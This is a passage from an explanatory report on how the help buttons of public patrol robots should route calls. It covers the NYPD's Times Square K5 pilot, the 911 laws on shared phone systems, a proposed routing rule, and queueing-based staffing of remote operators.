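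Manufacturers can reduce false presses by covering the button, requiring the caller to hold it down, or asking the caller a question. Each of these delays the call, and the formula from the Huntington Park discussion shows the effect. Suppose the robot connects a caller in 20 seconds, a phone takes 30, and people give up on the robot after 30. Someone with a phone should then try the robot first only if they are at least 75% sure that it works. Making the caller hold the button for three seconds raises this threshold to 81%, and a question that takes eight seconds raises it to 94%. For someone without a phone, who needs five minutes to find help another way, the threshold is about 10% in all three cases.

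The few seconds therefore matter little to the people who most need the button, who are in greater danger of never completing the extra step. An attacker may pull someone away after one second, and a person with weak hands may not manage to hold the button down. EENA similarly notes that a car system that responds only to verified accidents fails people who are unable to speak. Embarrassment is another obstacle. Meng and colleagues cite a 2010 study which found that many older people with an alarm pendant don't press it in a real emergency because they don't want to burden others. A warning about misuse next to the button could put off the same people.

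It is usually better for the robot to place the call at the first press and let the operator sort out mistakes. In Finland, the first call of an invalid eCall event lasted 36 seconds on average. At that length, a hypothetical ten false presses a day would take six minutes of the operator's time, which a guard desk can handle. An emergency dispatcher has less time to spare, and Finnish rescue services send a unit whenever they cannot rule out an emergency, so a hold-down button makes more sense on robots that call 911 directly.

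As a compromise, the robot could connect the call at once when someone holds the button and treat a brief tap as a possible mistake. After a tap, it would stop and ask whether the person needs help, then place the call after ten seconds unless someone cancelled. Silence would count as a yes, as it does with Meng's robot. A person who taps once and collapses would wait ten seconds longer for the call.

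Call-back, in which the operator rings the robot after a dropped call, requires nothing of the caller but often fails in cars. EENA explains that mobile networks block many of the numbers assigned to eCall, and CEPT reports that 66% of French eCalls in 2019 came from international numbers of this kind. A robot's modem may have the same type of number, so the buyer should test whether it can receive calls. The robot must also stay where it is, or the caller may no longer be nearby when the operator rings back.

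Reed lists remotely blocking misused devices as one possible remedy for false alarms. On a public robot, blocking the button because of one prankster would also block it for the next person in danger. An operator who sees a group of laughing teenagers on the video can end the call instead.

### A collapse in a parking garage

Suppose that a woman finds a man lying between two cars and runs to a patrol robot. The times below are invented.

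- **0 seconds.** She steps in front of the robot and presses the button. It stays where it is, cuts off a message about locking car doors, and turns on its yellow light. It plays "Calling the security desk. Please stay here."
- **2 seconds.** The desk receives the words "Level 2, north side, bay 214" and live video.
- **20 seconds.** A guard answers and confirms the connection, and the light turns green. He asks what has happened.
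- **35 seconds.** She has explained that the man won't wake up. The guard keeps her on the line and calls the emergency dispatcher on another phone.

If the robot had continued at the K5's top speed of 3 mph, it would have been about 27 metres away by the time the guard answered. The woman would have had to leave the man behind to follow it, and the guard would have seen the wrong part of the garage.

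The guard now has to decide whether the robot stays or moves. If the man is a few metres away, it should stay. The woman can hear instructions through the loudspeaker while she uses both hands to help him, and the light shows the ambulance crew where to go. If he is lying 40 metres away, the robot is more useful beside him and, at 3 mph, would get there in about 30 seconds. The guard can send the woman ahead, keep the line open and give the dispatcher the new position.

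If a step or a closed ramp makes that impossible, the guard could ask her to call him on her own phone, or find a second person to stay by the robot and shout his instructions to her. If the robot is blocking the lane that the ambulance needs, he should announce the move and shift the robot just far enough to clear the way.

Once the dispatcher has sent a crew, the screen shows that an ambulance is coming, and the yellow light stays on even if the guard hangs up to meet the crew at the entrance. If the call drops while the crew is on its way, the robot stays where it is and redials, because the crew is already heading to that bay.

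## Where the request goes

In the parking garage example, a guard answered the robot's call and then phoned the emergency dispatcher. At another site, pressing the same button might call the robot's maker, a city helpline or the dispatcher directly. The client chooses who gets the call, usually when it sets up the robot. Whoever answers has only the cameras, staff and local knowledge available at their desk.

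| Destination | Who answers | What they can see | Whom they can send |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maker's monitoring centre | An analyst, often in another city or state | The robot's live video and position | Usually nobody directly |
| Site's guard desk | A guard or a night clerk | The building's cameras, and the robot's if the desk has the software | Guards on foot |
| Non-emergency line | A call-taker for the city | Normally nothing | Nobody at once |
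| Emergency dispatcher | A call-taker at the public emergency centre | A phone number and a location, if the call carries them | Police, fire crews, an ambulance |

### The four destinations

The request can go to an analyst at the **maker's monitoring centre**, who watches the video, asks what is wrong, looks up who covers the site and phones them to explain. The analyst knows the machine and can drive it out of the way, and one team can cover many sites all night. But the caller gets help only if the second phone call also succeeds. An analyst far away may not know that a gate is locked after ten. The analyst may also not answer at all, as seems to have happened in Huntington Park.

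The **guard desk** is closest. A guard can walk over with a first-aid kit, open a gate and show the ambulance crew the way. But a lone guard cannot staff the desk while patrolling the building, and a client that leased a robot to employ fewer guards will have an empty desk more often than most. Guards also work for the site's owner, and someone reporting an assault by a guard would reach that guard's colleagues.

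Many **non-emergency lines** open with a recorded menu, which a robot with a single button cannot get through. If a call does get through, the call-taker has to find out that it comes from a robot and where the robot is. In an emergency, the call-taker can only transfer the call, and the robot's location may not go with it.

The **emergency dispatcher** is the only one of the four who can send every kind of crew, and can talk someone through first aid while the crew is driving. Dispatchers normally can't see through the robot's cameras or move it. They need a correct location and an open line, and they have other callers waiting.

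### The robot in Times Square

New York tried sending help requests to the non-emergency line. On 22 September 2023, Mayor Eric Adams introduced a K5 robot that the police had leased for the Times Square subway station. According to the New York City Mayor's Office transcript, he promised a button that "connects you immediately to a live person" at any hour, for questions or to report an incident, and later called it "the emergency button". Michael Kemper, the police chief in charge of transit, said the robot could connect riders to "immediate assistance". The robot worked only from midnight to 6 a.m., so at most the person answering the line could be available around the clock.

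Fox 5 NY's *'Kind of scary'* repeated the promise that the button reached a live person around the clock, and Schwach (2023), in *Bots and robbers*, told readers in Queens that they could use the robot to report crimes. One television station reportedly described a panic button that alerts officers. 1010 WINS's *'WELCOME TO NYC, K5'* (2023) noted that the robot had "NYPD" written on it. A rider would therefore have expected a police officer to answer.

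The button on the NYPD's K5 robot called 311. Columbia News Service reported this after the overnight patrols began on 9 October, and Gothamist's *There's a new sheriff in Times Square … and it's an NYPD robot* (2023) confirmed it in November. When a Gothamist reporter pressed the coin-sized button, the call went through, but the 311 dispatcher could not hear anything. According to *NYPD Launches K5 Knightscope Robot at Times Square Subway Station*, from the Indonesian news site VOI, pressing the button produced a loud sound and then a notice that the call might be recorded. If so, the line would have seemed to work.

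One test doesn't prove that the line was always silent, and Gothamist did not establish the cause of the silence. City inspectors counted 16 microphones on the K5, but the call may not have used them, or the volume may have been too low. None of these accounts describes a call that worked.

A silent call does more harm at 311 than at 911. A 911 dispatcher who hears nothing usually has a number and a location, and may call back or send someone to check. A 311 call-taker spends most of the day answering questions about city services and will probably assume a bad connection.

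The robot's video went to police headquarters in lower Manhattan, according to Gothamist. Officials said at the launch that the police could watch it live "in some circumstances". An officer there might have seen a frightened rider press the button without hearing what the rider said, while the 311 call-taker could hear the rider but presumably had no picture. Sending the call to headquarters would have fixed this. Neither the launch remarks nor the published police policy gives a reason for choosing 311. A plausible reason is that the robot drew crowds of late-night selfie takers and officials didn't want them calling 911.

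### What the New York documents cover

New York's POST Act, a 2020 city law, requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use. The NYPD covered the robot in *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023), a policy otherwise about Digidog, the department's robot dog, and about cameras that officers throw or push round corners on poles. In the December 2023 version, the department wrote that the robot allows two-way communication between police personnel and anyone near it, but did not mention the button or 311.

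Both descriptions may be accurate. The police may have been able to speak through the loudspeaker while the button called somebody else. But anyone who read the policy to find out who would answer would have got the wrong idea. The POST Act covers what the police collect and who may see it, so it did not require the department to publish the number that a help button dials.

The public also got conflicting information about whether the robot recorded sound. Adams had promised it would not, but Columbia News Service saw a notice printed on it that read "K5 recording audio and video for your safety." The city's inspectors later wrote that the K5 kept video and acoustic data for 30 days. If they were right, the robot may have been storing sound during the same weeks that a 311 dispatcher heard none.

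Those inspectors work for the Inspector General for the NYPD, an office within the New York City Department of Investigation. Their 2024 report, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report*, quotes the mayor's promise about the button but does not test it. They asked the police for records of the pilot and received only a deployment plan dated 6 October 2023, which set a fixed route along a passageway near the Seventh Avenue line. They also asked how the pilot had gone and had received nothing by the time they published. They could not tell whether the police had followed their own policy.

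The inspectors did fault the statement that the robot posed no known health or safety issues, citing the child in the California shopping centre and a K5 that drove into a fountain in Washington in 2017. They recommended that the police disclose such risks if they ever use a K5 again. The police accepted this recommendation, according to *Testimony of DOI Commissioner Jocelyn E. Strauber on the POST Act* (Strauber, 2025), though they had already told the inspectors that they had no plans to use one. The latest version, NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2026), lists only pole-mounted and handheld cameras, and the robot appears only in the table of past changes.

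The city never published how many people pressed the button or what happened when they did. The number was probably small and the consequences minor, because two officers had to accompany the robot at all times, according to Police1. One detective on that duty told Columbia News Service that anyone with a question for the robot could ask the officer next to it. But West Side Spirit's *Robot Cop in Times Square, a Fiasco from the Start* reports that a dozen officers guarding the robot during a protest, while it stood switched off behind barricades, said they didn't know what it did.

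Adams had said the robot would patrol alone after the pilot, which would have left a rider at 3 a.m. with the 311 line and no officer to turn to. But officers were still accompanying the robot when the pilot ended in early February 2024, according to WABC's *NYPD security robot that patrolled Times Square subway station* (2024). The robot couldn't use stairs and never left the block-long mezzanine, so people on the platforms, where riders are most likely to fear being pushed, could not have reached its button.

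### Why a distant centre cannot simply dial 911

The phone network sends each 911 call to the emergency centre that covers the place the call comes from. Suppose that a robot in Ohio calls its maker's monitoring centre in California and the analyst hears that a man has collapsed. If the analyst dials 911, the call will reach dispatchers in California, who will have to find their colleagues in Ohio and pass it on. The same problem can occur over shorter distances. Daxbot's staff in Philomath watched a garage in another county, so an ordinary 911 call from their office would probably have gone to the wrong centre too.

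A monitoring centre can work around this by keeping, for every robot, the ordinary ten-digit number of the emergency centre that covers its site. A call to that number arrives without automatic location data, so the analyst has to read out the address, and the emergency centre may answer it after 911 calls. Someone also has to update the list whenever a client moves a robot.

A 911 call normally carries a call-back number and the caller's location, but calls from shared phone systems in hotels, offices and campuses have long been an exception. The US Federal Communications Commission's *Implementing Kari's Law and Section 506 of RAY BAUM'S Act* (2019) explains that emergency centres often saw only the number of the system's outgoing line and could not tell which phone, or which building on a campus, the call came from. A robot connected to such a system could appear to be calling from the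 address of the company's main switchboard.

The robot is better placed than the analyst to call 911 because it is already at the scene. If it calls over its own mobile connection, the network should send the call to the local centre. The analyst can then join as a third party and describe what the video shows. The robot's modem and phone plan must allow emergency calls, which a data-only connection may not. The buyer should check this with the maker and the local emergency centre before the robot goes out.

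### Kari's Law, RAY BAUM's Act and robots

In 2013 Kari Hunt's estranged husband attacked and killed her in a motel room in Marshall, Texas. Her nine-year-old daughter tried four times to call 911 from the room phone. The calls never went through, because the motel's system required callers to dial 9 before any outside number and the girl did not know that.

Kari's Law, which Congress passed in 2018, applies to manufacturers, installers and operators of shared phone systems sold or installed since mid-February 2020. Users must be able to dial 911 without a prefix from "any station equipped with dialing facilities", according to the FCC rule reproduced by FindLaw. As soon as someone calls 911, the system must also alert a front desk, a security office or another suitable person, without delaying the call, so that staff can let emergency crews in.

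The second law, RAY BAUM's Act, also dates from 2018 and led the FCC to require a "dispatchable location" with calls from these systems. This is a verified street address plus whatever else a crew needs to find the caller, which in a tall building is usually the floor and room.

Congress was thinking of desk phones. Whether the rules reach a robot depends mostly on how it connects:

- A robot that calls over its own mobile line probably counts as a mobile phone, and the FCC left the existing location rules for mobile carriers unchanged.
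- A robot that works as an extension of a hotel's phone system belongs to a system that the rules cover. The FCC includes systems that can only make outgoing calls.
- An intercom that reaches the guard desk over a purely internal link, with no way out to the public network, falls outside the rules.

Even in the second case, the right to dial 911 directly probably doesn't help a passer-by much, because a robot with one button that always calls a number the client chose arguably has no "dialing facilities". If the client sets that number to 911, the location rule should apply, though the robot doesn't fit the FCC's categories well. The FCC distinguishes fixed phones, which a professional has to move, from devices that the user can carry around. A patrol robot moves by itself, and its user can't take it anywhere. It looks closer to a cordless office phone, for which the FCC prefers an automatic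 address but accepts coordinates that identify the building and approximate floor. A robot that navigates by its own map should be able to provide those coordinates easily.

Neither law requires a help button to call 911, or to call anyone, but the FCC's reasoning does bear on such buttons. Verizon proposed limiting the rules for outgoing-only systems to those from which users would expect to reach 911. The FCC refused, citing public safety groups who argued that callers in an emergency shouldn't have to slow down and work out whether a device can reach 911. That argument seems even stronger for a machine in police colours that the caller has never used. The FCC also requires text-message providers to send an automatic reply when someone texts 911 where the service isn't available. A robot that cannot complete a call could similarly tell the person to find a phone.

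Sites can sometimes have their own staff answer emergency calls first. The FCC's *911 Direct Dialing, Notification, and Dispatchable Location Requirements for Multi-Line Telephone Systems*, a set of questions and answers from agency staff, discusses plants that handle hazardous materials and send 911 calls to an in-house response team. The staff do not read Kari's Law as forbidding this where the local emergency centre knows and agrees. A client whose robot has a button labelled "911" that rings at a guard desk would be wise to get the same agreement.

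Phone systems installed before the law took effect may still need the extra 9, unless a major upgrade has brought them under the rules or a state law covers them. A robot set to call "911" through one of these systems could fail as the motel phone did. The installer should check with a test call, scheduled in advance with the local 911 centre.

The nearest European equivalent to Kari's Law is Article 109 of the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive. It requires member states to ensure that people can call 112 free of charge and that the caller's location reaches the most appropriate emergency centre. For private networks that can call out, states need only promote access to 112, especially where the network's owner offers no easy alternative. This is weaker than Kari's Law, and it leaves national rules and the site to determine, for the most part, where a robot's help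 button connects.

### What a relay costs in time

The next table compares routes to the point where the dispatcher has finished asking questions. All the times are invented.

| Route | Steps | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The button calls the dispatcher | 10 s to answer, 60 s of questions | 70 s |
| Relay through a guard or analyst | 30 s to answer, 45 s of questions, 30 s to reach the dispatcher, 60 s of questions | 165 s |
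| Relay in which the first person asks one question and has the robot call the dispatcher | 30 s to answer, 10 s for the question, 10 s for the dispatcher to answer, 60 s of questions | 110 s |
| Nobody answers, and the robot calls the dispatcher after 40 s | 40 s of ringing, 10 s to answer, 60 s of questions | 110 s |

The full relay takes 95 seconds longer than the direct call. A well-prepared guard might shorten the dispatcher's questions but can't close the gap, because the first person's part alone takes 75 seconds. A delay that wouldn't matter to a driver with a flat tire is very long for someone whose heart has stopped.

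If the robot passes the request on by itself after 40 seconds, a relay that nobody answers is 55 seconds faster than one that a guard answers. The guard's 45 seconds of questions account for most of the difference. The guard has little need to ask how the man fell or how old he is before calling for an ambulance, since the dispatcher will ask anyway. The guard only needs to ask, "Is anyone hurt or in danger?" If the answer is yes, the guard should bring the dispatcher onto the line and let the caller answer the rest.

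The table leaves out what a guard can do before an ambulance arrives. A guard two minutes' walk away will almost always get there first, possibly with a defibrillator. Direct emergency calls lose this advantage if nobody tells the guard desk. Kari's Law offers a good model, in which the emergency call goes out directly and the desk is alerted at the same time.

### A routing rule

The rule below is one way to combine these desks when the robot's site has a guard desk and its maker runs a monitoring centre. The time limits are proposals, and a site should adjust them after measuring how fast its own people answer.

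```
WHEN someone makes a help request:
    place = the robot's position in words
    first = guard desk if on duty, otherwise monitoring centre
    second = monitoring centre if first is the guard desk,
             otherwise the guard on call

    0 s:   call first; send place and video
           show whom the robot is calling

    20 s, no person has answered:
           call second as well; keep first ringing
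           play "If you have a phone, call 911 now"

    40 s, no person has answered:
           call the emergency dispatcher from the robot
           play place once, then open the microphone
           keep alerting first and second

    70 s, no person has answered:
           play "No answer. Please find a phone or another person"
           show place on the screen
           redial every 30 s until a person answers

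WHEN a person at first or second answers:
    they press a key to prove that they are not voicemail
    stop ringing the other desk
    they ask "Is anyone hurt or in danger?" and choose:

    yes, or the caller cannot speak:
           robot calls the emergency dispatcher
           everyone stays on the line; a guard sets out
    a problem on the site:
           send a guard; keep the request open
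    a question or complaint:
           answer it, or transfer to the non-emergency line
    nothing wrong:
           close the request

IF the line drops before anyone closes the request:
    call the same person again
    after 20 s without an answer, continue from the 40 s step
```

The non-emergency line is used only for transfers, after a person has established that nobody is in danger. When it is the first destination, as it was in New York, someone in trouble must first go through an operator who cannot see them or send anyone.

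At 20 seconds, the robot calls a second desk while the first keeps ringing. If it hung up on the first desk, a guard who picked up at second 21 would find a dead line. Whoever answers presses a key to confirm, which matters for the same reason as the green light in the previous section. Without that step, the robot would treat an answering machine as a person and never start the fallback.

The automatic call at 40 seconds needs the local emergency centre's agreement, and some places restrict machines that dial 911 with a recorded message. If the centre refuses, the client has to offer something else, such as a second desk staffed around the clock. If the client can't, it should state on the robot that calls for help may go unanswered at night.

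An attacker standing nearby would learn from the robot's announcements at 20 and 70 seconds that nobody has answered yet. A site where assaults are a greater concern than collapses could show these messages as text instead of playing them aloud, though blind callers could not read them.

### When direct calls would flood dispatchers

Sending every press straight to 911 would save the relay's 95 seconds in each real emergency, but dispatchers would also have to handle all the other presses. If robots matched the Finnish car buttons, with 94% false calls of 36 seconds each, dispatchers would spend about nine and a half minutes on false calls for each real one.

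This matters more as the number of robots grows. If we assume, for illustration, that each robot's button is pressed ten times a day, one robot would add little work even for a small centre. A city with 300 robots would produce 3,000 calls a day, and the false ones would take about 28 hours to answer. That is more than one dispatcher could handle working around the clock, not counting any crews sent out to check.

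Under the routing rule, dispatchers would get far fewer calls. If the guard desks and monitoring centre answered 95% of presses within 40 seconds, 150 calls would go to the dispatchers automatically each day, and the false ones would take them less than an hour and a half. Desk staff would also forward the calls they judged urgent. Whether the desks can answer 95% in time depends on their staffing.

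The daily average also understates the load at the worst hours, because false presses would cluster on New Year's Eve or after a football match, when dispatchers are already busy. A faulty software update could make a whole fleet call at once, so the maker should limit the fleet's automatic calls per minute and phone the emergency centre when the fleet reaches the limit. The limit should hold back repeat calls first and still let through the first press on any one robot.

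Direct dialling makes sense for a few robots on a site with no guard at night, but little sense for a robot that people photograph in Times Square. A police desk watching the robot's video could have taken the calls there and brought in 911 when someone was hurt.

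## How many people must be on call

Salem's Daxbots cost $12 an hour, about a third of the price of a guard. If a remote operator costs as much as a guard, that fee covers about 20 minutes of the operator's time in each hour. The maker therefore needs each operator to serve at least three such contracts to cover the operator's pay, before any spending on the robot or repairs. The business case for these machines depends on one person looking after many robots, so two people who press help buttons at the same moment may be competing for the same operator.

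### Load and waiting time

The arrival rate is the number of requests that reach the operators per hour. The handling time is how long one request keeps an operator busy, including any phone call to a guard or a dispatcher. Multiplying them gives the offered load, the average number of operators who would be busy if no request had to wait.

In a hypothetical fleet of 100 robots, operators receive 50 requests an hour and spend three minutes on each. That is 150 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 2.5 operators. Two operators could handle only 40 requests an hour, so the queue would grow by ten requests each hour. Three could keep up, but people would still wait a long time for help.

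The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how long in the early twentieth century, for telephone exchanges. His Erlang C formula, which D'Auria (2011), in *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula*, describes as a tool for sizing large call centres, gives the chance *C* that a caller finds every operator busy. For a load *a* and *c* operators,

*C* = *X* / (*S* + *X*)

where *X* = (*aᶜ* / *c*!) · *c* / (*c* − *a*)

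and *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

With four operators and a load of 2.5, *S* is 9.23 and *X* is 4.34, so *C* is 4.34 / 13.57, or 32%. The mean wait over all callers is *C·h* / (*c* − *a*), where *h* is the handling time. The share of callers who wait longer than *t* is *C* · e^(−(*c* − *a*)*t*/*h*).

| Operators | Callers who have to wait | Mean wait | Wait of 15 seconds or less | Still waiting after 40 seconds |
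| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 70% | 253 s | 33% | 63% |
| 4 | 32% | 38 s | 72% | 23% |
| 5 | 13% | 9 s | 89% | 7% |
| 6 | 5% | 2.4 s | 96% | 2% |

Adding a fourth operator cuts the mean wait by more than three and a half minutes, while adding a sixth cuts it by seven seconds. Three operators are busy 83% of the time, which leaves them almost no slack when requests arrive in clumps. Six operators are busy only 42% of the time, so someone reviewing the budget will be tempted to cut two of them.

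The last column shows how the cut would affect emergency dispatchers. Under the routing rule proposed earlier, a request that nobody has answered after 40 seconds goes to the emergency dispatcher. Unless a second desk answered them, about 11 requests an hour would reach 911 with four operators on call, and about one with six.

The result is also sensitive to handling time. Suppose one request in ten is a real emergency, in which the operator stays on the line for 15 minutes until the ambulance arrives. The average handling time rises to 4.2 minutes and the load to 3.5. With six operators, the mean wait is then about 18 seconds instead of 2.4.

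Larger fleets need fewer operators per robot. *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) describes a common rule that sets the staff at the load plus a constant times the square root of the load. A fleet four times as large therefore needs about twice as many operators beyond the load. In the example, 100 robots need six operators to answer 90% of requests within 15 seconds, and 200 robots need nine.

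If the same 100 robots are split among ten sites, each with one person at a desk, each desk has a load of only 0.25, yet a quarter of its callers find the operator busy and the mean wait is 60 seconds. These ten people would give much worse service than six in one room. This is an argument for the maker's monitoring centre over the guard desk, although operators at the centre cannot walk over to anybody.

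### The 911 answering standard

The table can be compared with the target that the National Emergency Number Association (NENA) publishes for American emergency centres. Under the 2020 edition, reproduced in Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*, centres "shall" answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and "should" answer 95% within 20. They measure from the call's arrival at the centre until two-way conversation can begin, and check the result at least monthly. NENA's *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available* gives the same figures. The 90% rule was still in use in February 2026, when LAPD (2026) described it as state-mandated in a report to the Los Angeles city council.

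Five operators in the example just miss the rule, at 89%. Six meet both parts of it, with 97% of callers answered within 20 seconds. But for the person at the robot, the wait begins when they press the button, not when the call reaches the desk, so a robot that takes five seconds to connect has used a third of the 15 seconds allowed. Relaying the call to a dispatcher adds more time.

Many emergency centres don't meet the rule. Atlanta answered 82.73% of its calls within 15 seconds, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta's E911 center slashes response times, aims for national standards* (2025), while neighbouring Cobb County answered about 95%. The Los Angeles police, who receive an average of 332 emergency calls an hour, used a calculator based on Erlang's work and found that they need 100 operators in each 24-hour period to meet the rule. They said they had only a fraction of the staff they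 needed.

The exact figures are a convention, and NFPA Journal (2023), the magazine of an American fire-safety body with a similar standard, reported that no scientific evidence shows they are vital. It also described an analysis of 1.2 million call records from 911 centres. The privately or independently owned centres, which accounted for a tenth of the records, had the worst answering times. The analysis did not cover robot monitoring rooms, but a city should still ask a private monitoring company for its measured answering times.

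A buyer could reasonably put the 90% rule into the contract, with the time measured from when the button is pressed. A fixed ratio of operators to robots would work less well, because a robot in Times Square gets many more presses than one in an office car park.

### Callers who give up

Erlang C assumes that callers wait until someone answers, but real people may give up. The usual correction, Erlang A, has each caller leave the queue after a random time if no one has answered. *M/M/c Queues and the Poisson Clumping Heuristic* (2019) describes this model.

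A short average wait can hide poor service when callers hang up. If callers in the example give up after 30 seconds on average and never try again, the mean wait with three operators falls from 253 seconds to about 7, because 24% of callers, 12 people an hour, leave without speaking to anyone. A monitoring company could truthfully report that seven-second average without disclosing how many callers gave up.

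*Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of call centres for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, found that Erlang A recommends too few staff because people who hang up redial and join the queue again. Los Angeles received 2,948,076 calls to 911 in 2024 and answered 2,400,789, so about 19% went unanswered. Some of those callers presumably got through when they called again, so the number of people who never reached anyone is smaller than the number of unanswered calls.

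Pressing a robot's button again is the equivalent of redialling, and Cogo Guebara did this in Huntington Park. The software should treat repeated presses on one robot as a single request that keeps its place in the queue. If the person leaves before anyone answers, an operator should still look at the video, because the caller may have collapsed or been dragged away. The monthly report should count these requests as unanswered.

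### One incident, many calls

The formula also depends on requests arriving independently, which they don't in emergencies. In *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems*, Martinez Jordan and Stiber (2024) simulate 911 calls as clusters, with each incident producing a burst of calls from the surrounding streets. They argue that simple Erlang formulas are often unsuitable for emergency centres for reasons like this.

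If a fire alarm goes off in a shopping centre and people press the buttons on ten robots at once, six free operators can answer six callers immediately. The other four wait an average of 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds respectively, even if nobody calls from any other site. An operator who can see that all ten requests come from one building could play "Leave by the nearest exit" through every robot there, then take the callers who need more help.

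*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) studies staffing at centres that support driverless vehicles, where a single event can produce many requests at once. A severe case occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when nearly a third of the city lost power. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, and the spike in requests caused a backlog that delayed answers and added to the congestion.

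People trying to reach Waymo also had to wait. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency crews, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). San Francisco's emergency department told KTVU that its dispatchers made 31 calls to that hotline (*Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). At the city's hearing, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests from its cars, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority. At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

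Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Its competitor Zoox says it monitors its remote staff's workload and takes robotaxis out of service when staff are overloaded. Patrol robots could do the same more easily, since nobody is riding in them. A robot that parks itself with its help button still lit makes no requests of its own to the desk.

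A staff sized for an ordinary day cannot cope when the whole fleet needs help at once. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support every car journey in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help per 397 hours of driving. If 147,000 vehicles needed a remote driver at the same time in an emergency, each operator would have almost eight vehicles to handle.

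Extra operators don't help when the network fails. The San Francisco blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A robot that has lost its connection should turn off the light on its help button and show that it can't place calls, so that nobody waits for an operator.

### Nights and breaks

Demand falls at night, but the number of operators can't fall in proportion. If the 100 robots produce only five requests an hour after midnight, the load is 0.25, as at the ten small desks. One operator again leaves callers waiting 60 seconds on average and answers about 77% of them within 15 seconds. Two operators cut the mean wait to three seconds. A lone operator also has no cover during toilet breaks.

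Filling six seats around the clock takes 1,008 hours a week, or about 25 people working 40 hours each. The driverless-shuttle company May Mobility gives its remote staff 80 minutes of breaks in a day of eight and a quarter hours, and at that rate the six seats need about 30 people. Using only two operators for eight quiet hours each night reduces this to about 23. A company could then truthfully advertise one operator for every 17 robots in the daytime while employing one for every four or five, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

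Driverless-vehicle companies described their shifts in letters to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora's remote staff support driverless trucks around the clock in 12-hour day or night shifts (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's typical shifts run from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., and the one-hour overlaps keep staff on duty during handovers. May Mobility's staff mostly finish at 6 p.m., so a similar schedule would not cover a robot that patrols a car park at night.

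### People before robots

Robots also send help requests, for instance when something blocks their way. If these requests join the same queue as the public's, each one can delay a person in trouble. If the 100 robots in the example make 50 requests an hour of their own, also at three minutes each, the load doubles to 5. The order in which the six operators take requests then greatly affects how long the public waits.

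| Rule for six operators | Mean wait for a person | Mean delay for a robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served | 106 s | 106 s |
| People go to the front of the queue | 30 s | 181 s |
| People go first, and operators break off work on a robot's request to answer them | 2.4 s | 209 s |

Putting people's calls at the front of the queue is not enough, because all six operators may be busy helping robots when a call comes in. Only the last rule gives the public the same service they would get if the robots never requested help. Under that rule each robot waits about 100 seconds longer, which is normally acceptable for a machine that can stop safely. Aurora says its trucks should still be able to pull off the road safely if nobody answers them, and stopping safely is easier for a patrol robot moving at walking pace.

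An exception applies when somebody is waiting on the robot. A delivery robot stuck on a dropped kerb may be blocking a wheelchair user, and one stuck across a fire exit could be more urgent than a call about a flat tire. The operator's software should mark such a request as coming from a person even if nobody has pressed a button. An emergency stop should never wait in this queue.

Tesla's letter to the senator describes help requests from riders and cars, and a queue that remote staff watch, but it doesn't specify which requests take priority. The San Francisco blackout suggests that companies should keep a separate line, with its own staff, for dispatchers and emergency crews. A fleet too small to staff a separate line can use the interruption rule instead.

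### What companies publish

The best published figures come from Waymo. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). In its letter to the senator, Waymo declines to give the ratio of operators to vehicles because it is confidential, but these figures work out to one agent for about 43 vehicles, some of which will have been charging or parked. The company also says in the letter that advice reaches a car in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies.

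Waymo's ratio of approximately 70 remote assistance agents to 3,000 cars doesn't show how often the cars need help, although Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) treats it as proof that they handle nearly everything on their own. Seventy agents working without a pause could give each car 84 seconds of attention an hour, enough for eight ten-second requests. Only the number of requests would settle the question, and according to Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven companies he asked refused to disclose it. His office also found that no federal standards govern remote assistance operations.

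Human Progress also reports, secondhand, that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since loosened the rule. At that ratio, the 100 robots in the example would need about 33 operators at a time.

Less information is available for security robots. Knightscope advertises instant text or email alerts when someone presses a help button on its emergency phones, but sending an alert doesn't show that anyone has read it. The company doesn't state how many robots each of its analysts covers or how quickly anyone answers. Daxbot's salesman estimated how many security machines the company had working, but not how many people watched them. Comparable figures for pavement delivery robots are hard to find. A city that wants to know how quickly someone answers will have to ask for the call log or press the button at 3 a.m. and time the response.

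### Watching many robots at once

The waiting times above are for operators who only answer requests, but many security clients also expect them to watch the cameras. With six operators for 100 robots, each has about 17 video feeds, and an operator who divided their time equally would see each robot for less than four seconds a minute. During a three-minute call, that operator sees none of the other robots.

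Alerts reduce the time operators spend watching cameras but add to their queue. Daxbot's staff in Salem watched the cameras whenever a robot detected a person. If each of the 100 robots detected a person six times an hour and an operator watched for 30 seconds each time, the alerts would add a load of 5, twice that of the help requests. Operators should answer the public's requests first, dropping an alert when someone calls.

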